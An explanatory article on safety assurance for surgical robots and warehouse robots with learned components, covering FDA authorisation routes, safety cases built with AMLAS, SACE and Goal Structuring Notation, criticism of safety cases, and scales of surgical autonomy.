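# Safety assurance for surgical robots and obstacle-avoiding robots with learned components

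## Surgical robots, mobile robots and the parts of them that learn

Safety assurance is the work of showing that a machine is acceptably safe for its intended use and checking that it stays so in service. For most of the history of robots, designers could say in advance how each part would behave, whether it was a motor, a brake, a switch or a program written line by line. Surgical robots and mobile robots now increasingly contain learned components, whose behaviour engineers fit to data instead of writing it out as rules. A typical example is a component that finds the bile duct in a camera image. To build it, engineers collect images in which surgeons have marked the duct, then run a procedure that adjusts the component's internal numbers until its output matches the marks. The resulting component can work very well without containing any rule that an inspector could read and compare with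 an anatomy textbook.

### How the two machines are built

Most surgical robots work by teleoperation, in which a surgeon moves hand controls and instruments inside the patient follow. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, calls these machines robotically-assisted surgical devices. The FDA's *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems* describes the usual layout. The surgeon sits at a console, sees the inside of the body through a three-dimensional endoscope (a camera on a thin tube) and steers the instruments. A bedside cart has three or four hinged arms, which hold the camera and instruments and reach the patient through small incisions. Another cart holds the light source, suction and rinsing pumps, and the unit that supplies current for cutting and sealing tissue.

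Software connects the console to the arms. If it responds late, the surgeon sees the instrument lag behind the hand and will overshoot. In September 2026, the FDA published a 50-page draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit. Its subjects include delay, stability, control of instrument position, picture quality, software and training, according to *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026).

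The FDA describes such a device as not really a robot, since it cannot operate without direct human control. That was a fair description of the early machines. The agency authorised the first robotic medical device in the 1990s, according to *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026), its notice for a workshop on 2 and 3 December 2026. It has now authorised more than 50 systems, according to *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. As the workshop's title suggests, some newer machines do part of the work themselves.

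A mobile robot drives itself around a building. Its sensors usually include laser scanners, which measure the distance to nearby objects, cameras, and wheel rotation counters. Localisation software compares the readings with a stored map to work out where the robot is. A planner chooses a path and a speed, and a motor controller turns them into wheel movements. On industrial robots, the system that stops the robot for people commonly bypasses the planner. A dedicated safety scanner monitors a zone ahead of the robot, and when anything enters it, a separate circuit cuts the drive power and applies the brakes. An engineer can therefore put a learned component in the planner and leave the stop alone, or make the stop itself depend on a learned component, which requires far stronger evidence.

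The consultancy Johner Institute groups surgical assistants and hospital transport robots together because they all combine sensors, actuators (the parts that produce movement) and control software. It distinguishes them by their degree of autonomy, meaning how much of the sensing, deciding and acting the machine does without a person.

### Where learning enters

Learned components do their work in perception, in advice or in action.

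Perception turns sensor data into a finding about the world, such as the outline of a duct or the position of a person four metres ahead. For example, in *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*, FDA official Heather Agler (2026) describes a function of the Touch Surgery Aide software that recognises and tracks surgical instruments in the camera picture, then marks on the screen where an instrument left the view.

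An advisory component suggests an action and leaves a person to carry it out. One example is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020 as the first heart-ultrasound software to use AI to guide its user. A warehouse equivalent would be software that suggests a route for a dispatcher to accept or refuse.

A policy is a component that maps what a robot senses to what it does. Imitation learning fits a policy to recordings of people doing a task. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) evaluated several such policies on suture following, the assistant's job of managing the thread while the surgeon sews. The study concluded that this kind of assistance is a feasible target for imitation learning, but that does not show that the policies are safe to use on patients.

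These uses sometimes overlap. Moon Surgical's Maestro system, another of Agler's examples, also uses machine learning to recognise and track instruments, but it then moves the camera to keep the chosen instrument in the centre of the picture. If the tracker in each product mistook a shiny clip for the tip of an instrument, Touch Surgery Aide would put a mark in the wrong place. The same error is more dangerous in Maestro, which could turn the surgeon's view away from a blade still inside the patient. Agler's list of the risks that autonomy adds includes the machine carrying out an error before the user can interrupt it. A component's tracking accuracy is therefore little help in judging safety unless we also know what the rest of the machine does with the output.

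Executive Order 14434, which the US president signed on 29 September 2026, directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". FDA (2026) adopted the new terms for new public documents from 16 November, including those about such components. The order defines the terms as covering the same technologies that US law calls artificial intelligence, so they do not imply superhuman ability, and even a simple instrument tracker counts as SI. Older guidance keeps its wording until its next substantive revision, so both terms will be in use for some time. The change puts no new requirement on manufacturers.

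### A clip in the abdomen and a person in the aisle

Surgical robots are commonly used to remove gallbladders. The gallbladder stores bile beneath the liver. A short tube, the cystic duct, connects it to the common bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut. The cystic artery supplies it with blood. To remove the gallbladder, a surgeon frees the cystic duct and artery from the surrounding tissue, closes each with clips and cuts between the clips. In the example used from here on, a robot does the clipping and cutting. Learned components find the duct and artery, a learned policy moves the instruments, and a surgeon supervises. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University have had a robot do the clipping and cutting on gallbladders taken from pigs.

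The injury surgeons fear most comes from mistaking the common bile duct for the cystic duct, which it can resemble in inflamed tissue. A robot that clips and cuts the common bile duct blocks or severs the liver's drainage. The patient may need reconstructive surgery and may suffer lasting liver damage or die. A badly seated clip on the artery causes bleeding.

The other example is a warehouse robot that carries loads along aisles where people also walk, and that must stop for them. It can knock a worker down, run over a foot or crush someone against a rack. Even a perfect detector cannot prevent every collision, because stopping takes room. If the robot travels at speed v, needs a time t to notice the person and apply the brakes, and then slows at a constant rate a, its stopping distance is

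d = vt + v²/(2a).

Suppose a robot travels at 2 metres per second, starts braking after a delay of 0.4 seconds, and decelerates at 2 metres per second squared. It covers 0.8 metres before it starts braking and another metre while braking, 1.8 metres in all, so it hits a worker who steps out from behind a rack one metre ahead. At half the speed, it stops within 0.65 metres and avoids the worker.

A warehouse robot is nearly always safe when it stands still, but a surgical robot cannot rely on stopping to prevent harm. Stopping does not repair a duct it has already cut, and stopping halfway through cutting an artery can be worse than finishing the cut.

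### Harm, hazard and risk

Harm is injury or damage to someone's health. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm: the warehouse robot moving towards a person it has not detected, or the surgical robot with its clip applier around the common bile duct. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. (The international standards ISO 14971, for medical devices, and ISO 12100, for machinery, use "hazard" more widely, for any potential source of harm, such as a blade or a heavy moving load. The narrower sense is handier here, because engineers can watch for a state of the system and count how often it arises.)

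The probability of harm splits into two factors:

P(harm) = P(hazard) × P(harm, given the hazard).

As a hypothetical example, if the warehouse robot heads for an undetected person once in 10,000 encounters, and the person fails to get clear one time in 20, then one encounter in 200,000 ends in a collision. A better detector lowers the first probability. Slower driving and wider walkways lower the second, and the company that runs the warehouse can arrange both without changing the software. Similar measures can do less for the gallbladder robot. Once it starts to close its scissors on the wrong duct, injury is close to certain, so almost all the protection has to come earlier, from a component that does not pick the wrong duct or from a surgeon who notices the error in the seconds before the cut.

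### Verification and validation

Verification checks whether a machine meets its specification, while validation checks whether a machine that meets the specification is fit for its use. For example, a specification might require a warehouse robot's detector to find a standing adult at up to five metres in 99.9 per cent of test images. If the detector scores 99.95 per cent, verification is complete. But if workers in that warehouse spend half the day crouching to read labels on the bottom shelf, the robot is still unfit for the building. More testing on standing adults would not reveal this problem, so someone has to observe the work in the warehouse.

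Learned components are hard to specify. Nobody can fully describe what a cystic duct looks like across all patients, so in practice developers use a set of labelled images instead of a definition. A good score shows only that the component agrees with those labels. Much of the safety assurance therefore depends on validation, which must check whether the images resemble the patients the robot will be used on, including those with inflamed or unusual anatomy.

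Machine-learning engineers add to the confusion by using "validation" in another sense. Their "validation set" is data held back from training, which they use to compare versions of a model and tune it. A good result on this data is part of development and does not establish that the system is fit for use, which is what safety engineers mean by validation.

Agler suggests reducing the risks of autonomy through both verification and validation. Bench tests and tests of precision and accuracy are mostly for verification, while clinical studies and human factors testing, in which developers watch real users handle the device, are mostly for validation.

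### Cleared, approved and certified

Product announcements often use these words as if each meant "proved safe". They name different decisions about different things.

A medical device is "authorised" if the FDA has cleared it, approved it or granted it De Novo classification. The FDA's database lists more than 6,000 types of device, from tongue depressors to robotic surgical systems, according to the agency's *Products and Medical Procedures*. A device's class largely determines what its manufacturer must do before selling it. Class I is for low risk, class II for moderate and class III for high. A 510(k) clearance, the usual route for class II, means that the FDA found the device substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. Class III devices need approval, for which the manufacturer has to show that the device itself is safe and effective. De Novo classification is for new kinds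 of low- or moderate-risk device that have no earlier device to compare with.

Agler warns that a class II device may need full approval once it has an autonomous function. The American surgeons' society SAGES goes further and argues that regulators designed the classes for devices with fixed functions, and that instruments combining hardware with AI software no longer fit that description.

Mobile-robot engineers usually use "certification" to mean certification of a safety function, which is a function whose failure immediately raises risk, such as stopping when a person enters the robot's path. ISO 13849 grades how dependable such a function must be, using performance levels from a to e. Each level corresponds to a range of probabilities of dangerous failure per hour, and engineers calculate a function's probability from component data and the circuit layout. An independent testing company,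 called a test house, examines the design and certifies that the function reaches a particular level, such as d. The certificate covers only that function, not the rest of the robot's behaviour.

A measured failure rate is the number of dangerous failures divided by the number of operations or hours in stated conditions. Two wrong-duct errors in 10,000 operations, for example, would be a rate of 0.02 per cent. Neither a clearance nor a performance level is a measured failure rate, so a cleared device may have an excellent rate or an unknown one. According to the FDA, the clearances of surgical robots for procedures such as hysterectomy and prostatectomy rest on 30 days of patient follow-up, so the evidence doesn't cover harm that appears later.

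### Who decides

The manufacturer makes most of the decisions about a surgical or mobile robot. It states the intended use, analyses the hazards and gathers the evidence. The outside parties involved differ between the two kinds of robot.

| | Surgical robot | Warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| Before sale in the US | The FDA clears or approves the device | No federal agency gives a comparable permission; buyers often ask for a test house's certificate |
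| Before sale in the EU | A notified body, an organisation appointed by a member state, assesses the device | The manufacturer declares conformity itself for most machines; some need a notified body |
| At the site | The hospital decides which surgeons may use it, and for which patients | The warehouse company sets routes, speed limits and walkways |

The bottom row is more important than its position suggests. The FDA checks that manufacturers provide adequate training programmes, but it does not supervise or accredit surgeons' training, and it generally does not regulate how doctors treat patients. The manufacturer, the physicians and the hospital are responsible for those matters, sometimes with help from professional societies and specialty boards. In the warehouse, a manager who moves a rack can create a blind corner one metre from the robot's route, and unless the company has its own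 procedure for such changes, nobody will recalculate the stopping distance.

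## What a safety case is and how one is built for a learned component

A safety case is a written, structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. A robot manufacturer uses one to explain why its hazard analyses, brake measurements, test scores and training records together show that the robot is safe enough. Engineers in nuclear power, rail, aerospace and defence first wrote safety cases for conventional machines, and the methods for learned components are adapted from theirs.

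### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the robot stops before it reaches a person standing in its path". Evidence consists of facts that other people can check, such as test results or the minutes of a design review. The argument connects the two. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a bridge from what we know or assume to the claim. For example, brake tests on an empty robot support the claim above only if a loaded robot stops as quickly or the engineers have allowed for the difference, so the argument needs to establish one or the other.

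Every claim also has a context that specifies what it covers, such as a particular robot model, set of aisles and level of lighting. An assumption is something the argument relies on without proving it, such as a dry floor. If the floor is wet, the argument fails even though the robot hasn't changed.

Engineers commonly draw safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). A rectangle, called a goal, holds a claim. A parallelogram, called a strategy, explains how the author split a goal into narrower ones. Each branch should end in a circle, called a solution, which points to evidence. Rounded boxes at the side hold context, and ovals hold assumptions and justifications. A diamond under a goal means that nobody has supported that goal yet. The diamond may be the most useful symbol, because a missing branch is easier to notice in a drawing than in 200 pages of prose.

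A clearly drawn safety argument can still contain bad reasoning. In *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021) wrote a safety case for a correction step that compensates when a pedestrian detector places its boxes imprecisely. When they translated the argument into formal statements and tried to prove it with theorem-proving software, they found that they had left out claims and mathematical concepts it needed.

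### How it differs from other safety documents

A completed checklist shows that someone did what was on the list, but the list may be wrong for this machine. A test report shows what happened in particular trials. The warehouse detector tested only on standing adults would have an excellent test report, but the report would not cover workers who crouch.

The document most like a safety case is the risk management file that ISO 14971 requires for medical devices. The file links each hazard to an estimate of its risk, the measures against it, a check that those measures work and a judgement on the remaining risk. For the gallbladder robot, one entry might link "clip applier around the common bile duct" to a screen on which the surgeon confirms the duct, and to a usability test of that screen. A safety case can reuse all of this. The standard also requires a judgement on the overall remaining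 risk, but manufacturers do not have to set out their reasoning as a chain of claims. A safety case requires that chain, so its author would have to state and support the claim that a surgeon who has confirmed 200 correct suggestions will still notice the first wrong one.

### Building the case in six stages

The best-known method for learned components is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out six stages that run alongside development. At the end of each stage, the team fills in a ready-made GSN pattern with its own details. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) works through an invented example, a stop-sign detector for a self-driving car.

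In scoping, the team starts from the hazards of the whole machine and works out what the learned component must do to control them. If a separate safety scanner already stops the warehouse robot, the requirements on its detector can be less strict. This stage produces descriptions of the machine, its surroundings and the component, along with safety requirements in ordinary engineering terms. Paterson and colleagues require a car's detector to find any stop sign on the car's path in 95 per cent of video frames within 80 metres, to report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1 per cent of frames, and to place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

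The team next turns these safety requirements into quantities it can measure on the model. Paterson and colleagues choose a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This common score for object detectors combines how many objects the detector finds, how many of its findings are real and how well its boxes fit. The detector must reach the same score across set ranges of rain, fog, glare, darkness and damage to the sign. As evidence, the team produces expert reviews, or simulations of a vehicle whose detector just meets the figures. Because accurate boxes could offset missed signs in the combined score, the team still has to show that 0.90 is enough to meet the original 95 per cent requirement. The 2021 guidance warns against relying too heavily on one measure.

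At the data stage, developers check whether the images are relevant to the operating domain, complete, accurately labelled and balanced. As evidence, they produce a justified list of data requirements, a log of where the data came from and the results of checking the data. In the stop-sign example, the images come from Germany and the car will drive in Britain, so the team removes images of signs that aren't used on British roads. It also finds too few images of heavy rain and adds synthetic ones. Developers need to take as much care over the labels as over the images. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of retinal images in which a model made 30 per cent fewer errors after its developers had the same three specialists settle the labels by adjudication instead of majority vote. Surgeons who mark the cystic duct in inflamed tissue will probably disagree too, so the gallbladder robot's developers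 would need a procedure for settling disagreements.

During learning, developers log the type of model they chose, the settings they tried and their reasons. They test candidate models on data set aside for the purpose. If several pass, they choose between them by weighing missed signs against false detections. The log and the internal test results are the evidence.

For verification, people independent of the developers test the chosen model on images the developers have never seen. They deliberately include a higher proportion of hard cases than everyday conditions would produce, such as a half-hidden sign in fog at dusk. They record the results, justify their choice of data and, where they can, add mathematical proofs about the model's behaviour.

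Deployment moves the model onto the machine's own computer, which may store the model's numbers less precisely than the developers' computers did, so the team repeats the tests on that hardware. It also records its assumptions about the setting and decides how to monitor them in service. Paterson and colleagues illustrate why this matters with a decision-support system for diagnosing prostate cancer. Clinical use revealed new hazards, including cases where the system made a correct positive finding but marked too little of the tissue on the accompanying map. The system's team then revisited its original hazard analysis.

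AMLAS is mainly for components that engineers train on labelled examples before sale, such as the gallbladder robot's duct detector. It is less suited to the policy that moves the instruments, because each movement changes what the policy sees next, and a small error can lead it into situations that its training data didn't cover. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to reinforcement learning, in which a component learns by trial and reward.

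### From "does not strike people" to a figure for the detector

The warehouse robot illustrates the early stages, using hypothetical numbers. Suppose the company accepts at most one collision per million encounters between a robot and a person, and that, as before, one person in 20 fails to get clear of a robot that has not detected them. To stay within that limit, the robot can head for an undetected person in at most one encounter in 50,000. The engineers allot half of this allowance to the detector and half to all other causes, such as faulty brakes.

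The detector must also find the person in time. At 2 metres per second the robot needs 1.8 metres to stop, so with a small margin it has to detect a stationary person before the gap shrinks to 2 metres. If the detector can recognise a person from 5 metres away, the robot takes 1.5 seconds to close the gap from 5 metres to 2. A camera running at ten frames a second takes 15 frames in that time, and detecting the person in any one of them is enough to trigger the stop.

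| GSN element | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal 1 | The robot does not strike people in the aisles (at most one collision in a million encounters) |
| Context | Speed up to 2 metres per second; clear view for 5 metres; adults |
| Assumption | 19 people in 20 get clear of a robot that has not detected them |
| Goal 2 | The robot heads for an undetected person in at most one encounter in 50,000 |
| Strategy | Split the allowance equally between the detector and the rest of the machine |
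| Goal 3 | The detector finds the person before the gap shrinks to 2 metres in all but one encounter in 100,000 |
| Goal 4 | The detector finds the person in a sufficient share of single frames |
| Solution | The score on the verification images |

The argument is weakest between Goal 3 and Goal 4. Let q be the probability that the detector misses a person in a single frame. If misses in different frames are independent, the probability of missing the person in all 15 is q¹⁵, and Goal 3 requires

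q¹⁵ ≤ 1/100,000, so q ≤ 0.46.

A detector that overlooks people in almost half of all frames is good enough if its misses are independent, but they rarely are. A worker who crouches in dark clothing in front of a dark rack looks much the same in every frame, so a detector that misses the worker once may miss them all 15 times. In the extreme case, the whole encounter fails as often as a single frame does, and q must be no more than 0.00001. The required detection rate can therefore be anywhere from 54 to 99.999 per cent, depending on how correlated the misses are, and engineers cannot work out which figure applies from a score on unrelated images.

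Engineers can avoid the problem by testing whole approaches. The requirement would then be that, in all but one of every 100,000 recorded approaches, the detector shall place a box on the person in at least one frame before the gap shrinks to 2 metres. It would cover approaches at up to 2 metres per second to people who are standing, crouching, bending or half hidden by a rack. Engineers can measure every part of this requirement, although a later section shows how many approaches they would need. The detector also needs a limit on false alarms, because a single false box now stops the robot. A worker who steps out from behind a rack one metre ahead is outside the stated context, so another branch of the safety case has to deal with that situation, probably by slowing the robot near the ends of racks.

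Hawkins and colleagues call the difference between what people intend and what the written requirements capture the "semantic gap". In 2025, Paterson and colleagues still listed how to define precise measures for safety requirements as an open question. AMLAS also assumes that the requirements given to the component are correct. If the company's figure of one person in 20 is wrong, the detector can meet its target and the robot will still hit too many people.

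### Extending the argument to the whole machine

York's companion method, SACE, is meant to support that assumption. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) starts from the claim that an autonomous system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. In eight stages, the team defines the operating context, identifies hazardous scenarios, specifies how the machine must behave to control them, derives safety requirements, justifies the design, looks for failures the design could introduce, plans for operation outside the intended context and verifies the result. SACE goes as far as setting requirements for individual components, and AMLAS is used from there for the learned ones.

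The stage on operation outside the intended context has no equivalent in an ordinary safety case. If the warehouse robot strays into a loading bay where low sun dazzles its camera, the team must show that the robot recognises the change and responds safely, for example by stopping. The change can be hard to recognise. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) add in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* that a component can also fail well within its operating domain, either because the training data included too few examples of a situation or because the component did not learn to handle it.

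SACE covers the work done on a single system before deployment. It does not cover safety management in service or several systems that collaborate, such as a fleet of 50 robots in a warehouse. It also assumes that someone has already defined "sufficiently safe".

UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, is designed for assessing safety cases, mainly for road vehicles that drive without human supervision. It gives long lists of topics, from sensor faults to maintenance, and the developer's safety case must cover each one or explain why it does not apply. The standard also calls for independent assessment and for measurements in service that would show when a claim has stopped being true. It sets no pass mark for the vehicle's safety. A manufacturer of warehouse robots could also use the lists, since they help an assessor notice what the safety case's author overlooked.

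Neither document has settled how to assure autonomous systems. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a June 2026 workshop report by Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, still describes the problem as unresolved.

### A driverless train

Few complete safety cases for learned components have been published. One of the fullest is Borg and colleagues' *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to the pedestrian detector in an emergency braking system. In *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (2025), Zeller and Schnitzer described its safety argument as huge despite the system's very restricted operating domain, and they could not tell whether the argument was complete.

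Zeller and Schnitzer of Siemens took a different approach for a driverless regional train that must detect obstacles on the track. They argued that the detector is safe if the team has dealt with every relevant way AI can undermine safety. They listed 22 such "AI safety concerns", including inaccurate labels and lack of robustness. For each concern, the team sets goals specific to the train, turns them into yes-or-no requirements and links evidence to each one.

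Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, show the method on a related component, which marks the pixels in a camera image that belong to the track. People who label the training images may disagree about whether "track" means only the metal rails or the whole structure. The team therefore writes labelling guidelines, tests the labellers on them and has an inspector review more than x per cent of the labels. It also trains one copy of the model on accurate labels and another on deliberately corrupted ones, then checks that

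|P(accurate) − P(corrupted)| ≤ ε,

where P is each copy's score on the same correctly labelled test images. The method is clear, but x and ε remain letters. Schnitzer and colleagues leave the values to a team of safety, AI and railway experts, because no general rule links such a score to the safety of a train. This is the same weak step as in the warehouse.

Zeller and Schnitzer identified suitable methods for 17 of the 22 concerns. Training curves and robustness tests provide evidence about the model, and statistical checks provide evidence about the data. Reviews and documentation cover matters such as poor design choices. For problems that appear only in operation, they propose test tracks or "shadow mode", in which the detector runs on an ordinary train without controlling it. They set one concern aside as irrelevant: that the objects to be detected might themselves change, since people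 will not evolve during the lifetime of a train. (New kinds of obstacle do appear, however, as anyone who has tripped over a rental scooter knows.)

The other four remained unresolved. The project could not show that synthetic images were close enough to real ones. It lacked the methods to find the unusual situations in which the detector might fail and to recognise unfamiliar scenes reliably in service. It did not address the detector's uncertainty, and it had not applied existing methods for noticing when conditions drift away from the training data.

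These gaps also weaken some of the 17. Schnitzer and colleagues test robustness by altering real images, for instance their brightness and contrast, and they acknowledge that someone must first show that the altered images resemble real bad weather. If the train project's robustness tests used such images, they rest partly on a claim that the project could not support. The number of concerns a team has closed is therefore a poor measure of the case's strength.

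### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

In 2011 Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made the best-known objection to safety cases, which is that people who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to stop once they have enough. In traditional hazard analysis, engineers look instead for ways the system could cause harm, which draws their attention to the evidence that an author of a safety case is tempted to skip. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists confirmation bias among the main criticisms of safety cases, along with too little guidance on writing good arguments and no adequate way to express uncertainty.

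The most serious example supporting the objection comes from the Nimrod Review of 2009. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the review, concluded that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the work as paperwork. They had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open. He believed a careful safety case would have revealed the fire risk.

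Safety case authors can be required to record any doubts, which safety engineers call defeaters, about their own claims. For example, "The verification images contain no crouching workers" would be a defeater for Goal 4, and the author would have to answer it with evidence or mark it as unresolved. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) cites work by Viger and colleagues on using AI to help generate defeaters, which could reduce the reliance on authors to find problems with their own claims.

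Another reply is to require independent assessment, as UL 4600 does. But the Nimrod project had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, which Haddon-Cave criticised for failing to do the job properly. Independent assessors help only if they have enough time and access to examine a case and the standing to reject it.

Assurance 2.0, which the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed in 2020, goes furthest. Authors must pursue doubts until they can credibly say that no remaining one would change the decision. They must also ask how well each piece of evidence separates the claim from its opposite. One way to measure this is the ratio

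P(evidence, if the claim is true) / P(evidence, if the claim is false).

Suppose a safe detector has a 99 per cent chance of passing a test on standing adults, and one that overlooks crouching workers has a 90 per cent chance. The ratio is 1.1, so a pass gives the engineers almost no evidence about which detector they have. If the chances on a test with crouching workers are 95 and 5 per cent, the ratio is 19, and a pass is much stronger evidence that the detector is safe. Calculating these ratios makes it harder for an author who wants reassurance to report the two passes as equal evidence.

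These replies only partly answer Leveson's objection, because an author can also write weak defeaters or pick convenient probabilities. The train study left four concerns open, which shows that a safety case can record failure candidly. But it came from a research project, and nobody's sales depended on the result. Commercial authors have more reason to close a concern early, so their assessors should focus on the branches that were easiest to close.

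### What the FDA has asked for

The known instance of the FDA asking for safety cases concerns infusion pumps, which deliver drugs and other fluids to patients at a controlled rate. The agency had found that manufacturers could have corrected many of the pumps' design problems during verification and validation, according to its notice in the Federal Register (2014). FDA's *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), which followed a 2010 draft, recommends that manufacturers include a safety case in submissions for new, changed or modified pumps. RAPS reported at the time that each newly developed pump should have its own case, with a claim, an argument and evidence. Like other FDA guidance, the document is not binding.

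There is no sign of a similar request for surgical robots. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* names them, but it lists only the titles of planned documents. The subjects reported from the September 2026 draft guidance do not include safety cases, though a news summary of a 50-page document could easily omit them. Unless the FDA asks for more in the final version, the gallbladder robot's manufacturer could submit its risk analysis and test reports separately, and the FDA's reviewers would have to work out whether a good score on duct images means that the robot will cut the right duct.

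## Degrees of autonomy and what human supervision is worth

The gallbladder robot's manufacturer can respond to doubts about the duct detector by pointing out that a surgeon is watching and can stop the robot before it cuts. How much protection this gives depends on which parts of the job the surgeon still does, which engineers and regulators usually describe with a scale of autonomy.

### The scale from 0 to 5

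*Medical robotics* (Yang et al., 2017) proposed the six levels of autonomy that most writers on surgery use. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker et al., 2024) adapted them as follows.

| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | Nothing; there is no robot | Everything |
| 1: robot assistance | Follows the surgeon's hands, perhaps filtering out tremor | Controls every movement |
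| 2: task autonomy | Carries out a preprogrammed action | Chooses the task and supplies its settings |
| 3: conditional autonomy | Proposes plans for this patient and carries out the approved one | Selects or revises the plan |
| 4: high-level autonomy | Chooses the best plan, makes minor changes during the operation and can finish alone | Approves the plan and supervises |
| 5: full autonomy | Plans and performs the whole operation, whatever happens | May step in but does not have to |

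The original scale put plain teleoperation at level 0, whereas Lee and colleagues put it at level 1, so the same robot can have different levels in different papers. Yang and colleagues expected the risk of harmful malfunctions to rise as human oversight decreased, and thought the FDA might put some future robots in class III.

IEC TR 60601-4-1, a 2017 technical report from the International Electrotechnical Commission, divides autonomy into four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. An engineer can ask whether the machine or the person performs each function. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022) describes the six levels of autonomy as a simplification of this approach. Lee and colleagues complain that the IEC report covers only technical measures and neglects how surgeon and robot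 work together. Still, the four functions are useful for machines that are hard to place on the six-level scale.

| Machine | Generates | Selects | Executes | Monitors | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone-milling robot | Robot | Surgeon | Robot | Both | 3 |
| Camera arm that follows an instrument | Robot | Surgeon, who picks the instrument | Robot | Both | 2 |
| Software that draws a path | Software | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon | None |
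| Gallbladder robot | Robot | Surgeon, who confirms the duct | Robot | Both | 3 |

The survey by Lee and colleagues puts Think Surgical's TSolution One, a bone-milling robot, at level 3. Its software plans a procedure around the patient's anatomy, and the robot then prepares the bone while the surgeon watches the cutting tool. *Surgery 4.0* (2026) puts bone milling at level 4, together with laser eye surgery, because in both the machine removes tissue by itself under supervision. But a laser that runs a programmed sequence with settings from the surgeon fits the survey's definition of level 2. The two papers disagree about whether a high level requires the machine to do the planning or only the cutting, so a level in a product brochure means little without its definition.

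The Maestro camera arm belongs at level 2 by analogy, since Lee and colleagues gave that level to Senhance, a surgical robot with automated camera control. Path-drawing software has no level because it moves nothing, and the survey excluded such navigation systems. A surgeon who follows a misplaced line can still cut the wrong structure. A later section covers incident reports about the navigation product TruDi.

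The levels are also a poor guide to risk. The survey puts a hair-transplant robot at level 3 and AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a waterjet, at level 2, although a mistake by AquaBeam would usually do the patient more harm. Lee and colleagues themselves say that risk depends on the procedure.

### What the FDA had cleared by the end of 2023

Lee and colleagues assessed how much autonomy surgical robots on the US market had. They downloaded the FDA's 510(k) and De Novo records from January 2015 onwards and searched its device identification database, collecting the last records in December 2023. One researcher screened 37,981 records and grouped the relevant ones by robot, which gave 49 robots. The team graded each robot by its most autonomous function, using published documents and company websites.

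It put 42 of the 49 robots (86 per cent) at level 1, four (8 per cent) at level 2 and three (6 per cent) at level 3. None reached level 4. Only 19 had accompanying clinical test data, including all three at level 3.

Few of these robots used machine learning. Two had machine-learning features in their FDA submissions, and companies advertised such features for three others, but these did not appear in the FDA summaries. Most of the autonomy came from conventional control software. A level 1 robot may therefore have a learned component that tracks instruments when a level 3 robot has no learned component at all.

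The survey is now three years old. In late 2025 the FDA cleared Medtronic's Hugo and CMR Surgical's Versius Plus (Alexander, 2025, *CMR, Medtronic secure FDA nod for robotic surgical systems*). Surgeons steer both from a console, which makes them level 1. The FDA has also cleared Maestro, whose self-moving camera is a more obvious step towards autonomy. There seems to be no newer count by autonomy level, since *The robotic PIANO*, a review from October 2026, still relies on the survey's.

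Robots with greater autonomy are in development. In August 2026, ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, announced grants of up to $175.3 million over five years for autonomous surgical robots, including robots that treat strokes from inside blood vessels (Medmarc, *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems*, 2026).

### The FDA's change of subject

*Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices* (2015), the background paper for an FDA workshop held that July, explained why the agency avoided the term "surgical robot". Under the definition it used, a robot must have a degree of autonomy, and no product then on the market performed minimally invasive surgical tasks autonomously. The paper stated that it did not set policy or express the FDA's formal views.

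The statement was narrower than it sounds. It concerned devices like Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci, which was then the only one of its kind on the US market. Lee and colleagues list two level 3 product lines, for prostate biopsy and hair transplants, that the FDA had first cleared in 2011. (They graded the newest version of each line, so the 2011 versions may have been less autonomous.)

The workshop of 2 and 3 December 2026 was specifically about robots with autonomous or remote capabilities. According to Medmarc, an insurer, the planned topics were terminology, technical considerations, probable benefits and risks, and future policy. The FDA's September draft guidance does not cover autonomous and remote systems, but its terminology already distinguishes local teleoperation, with the console in the patient's operating room, from remote teleoperation, with the console elsewhere.

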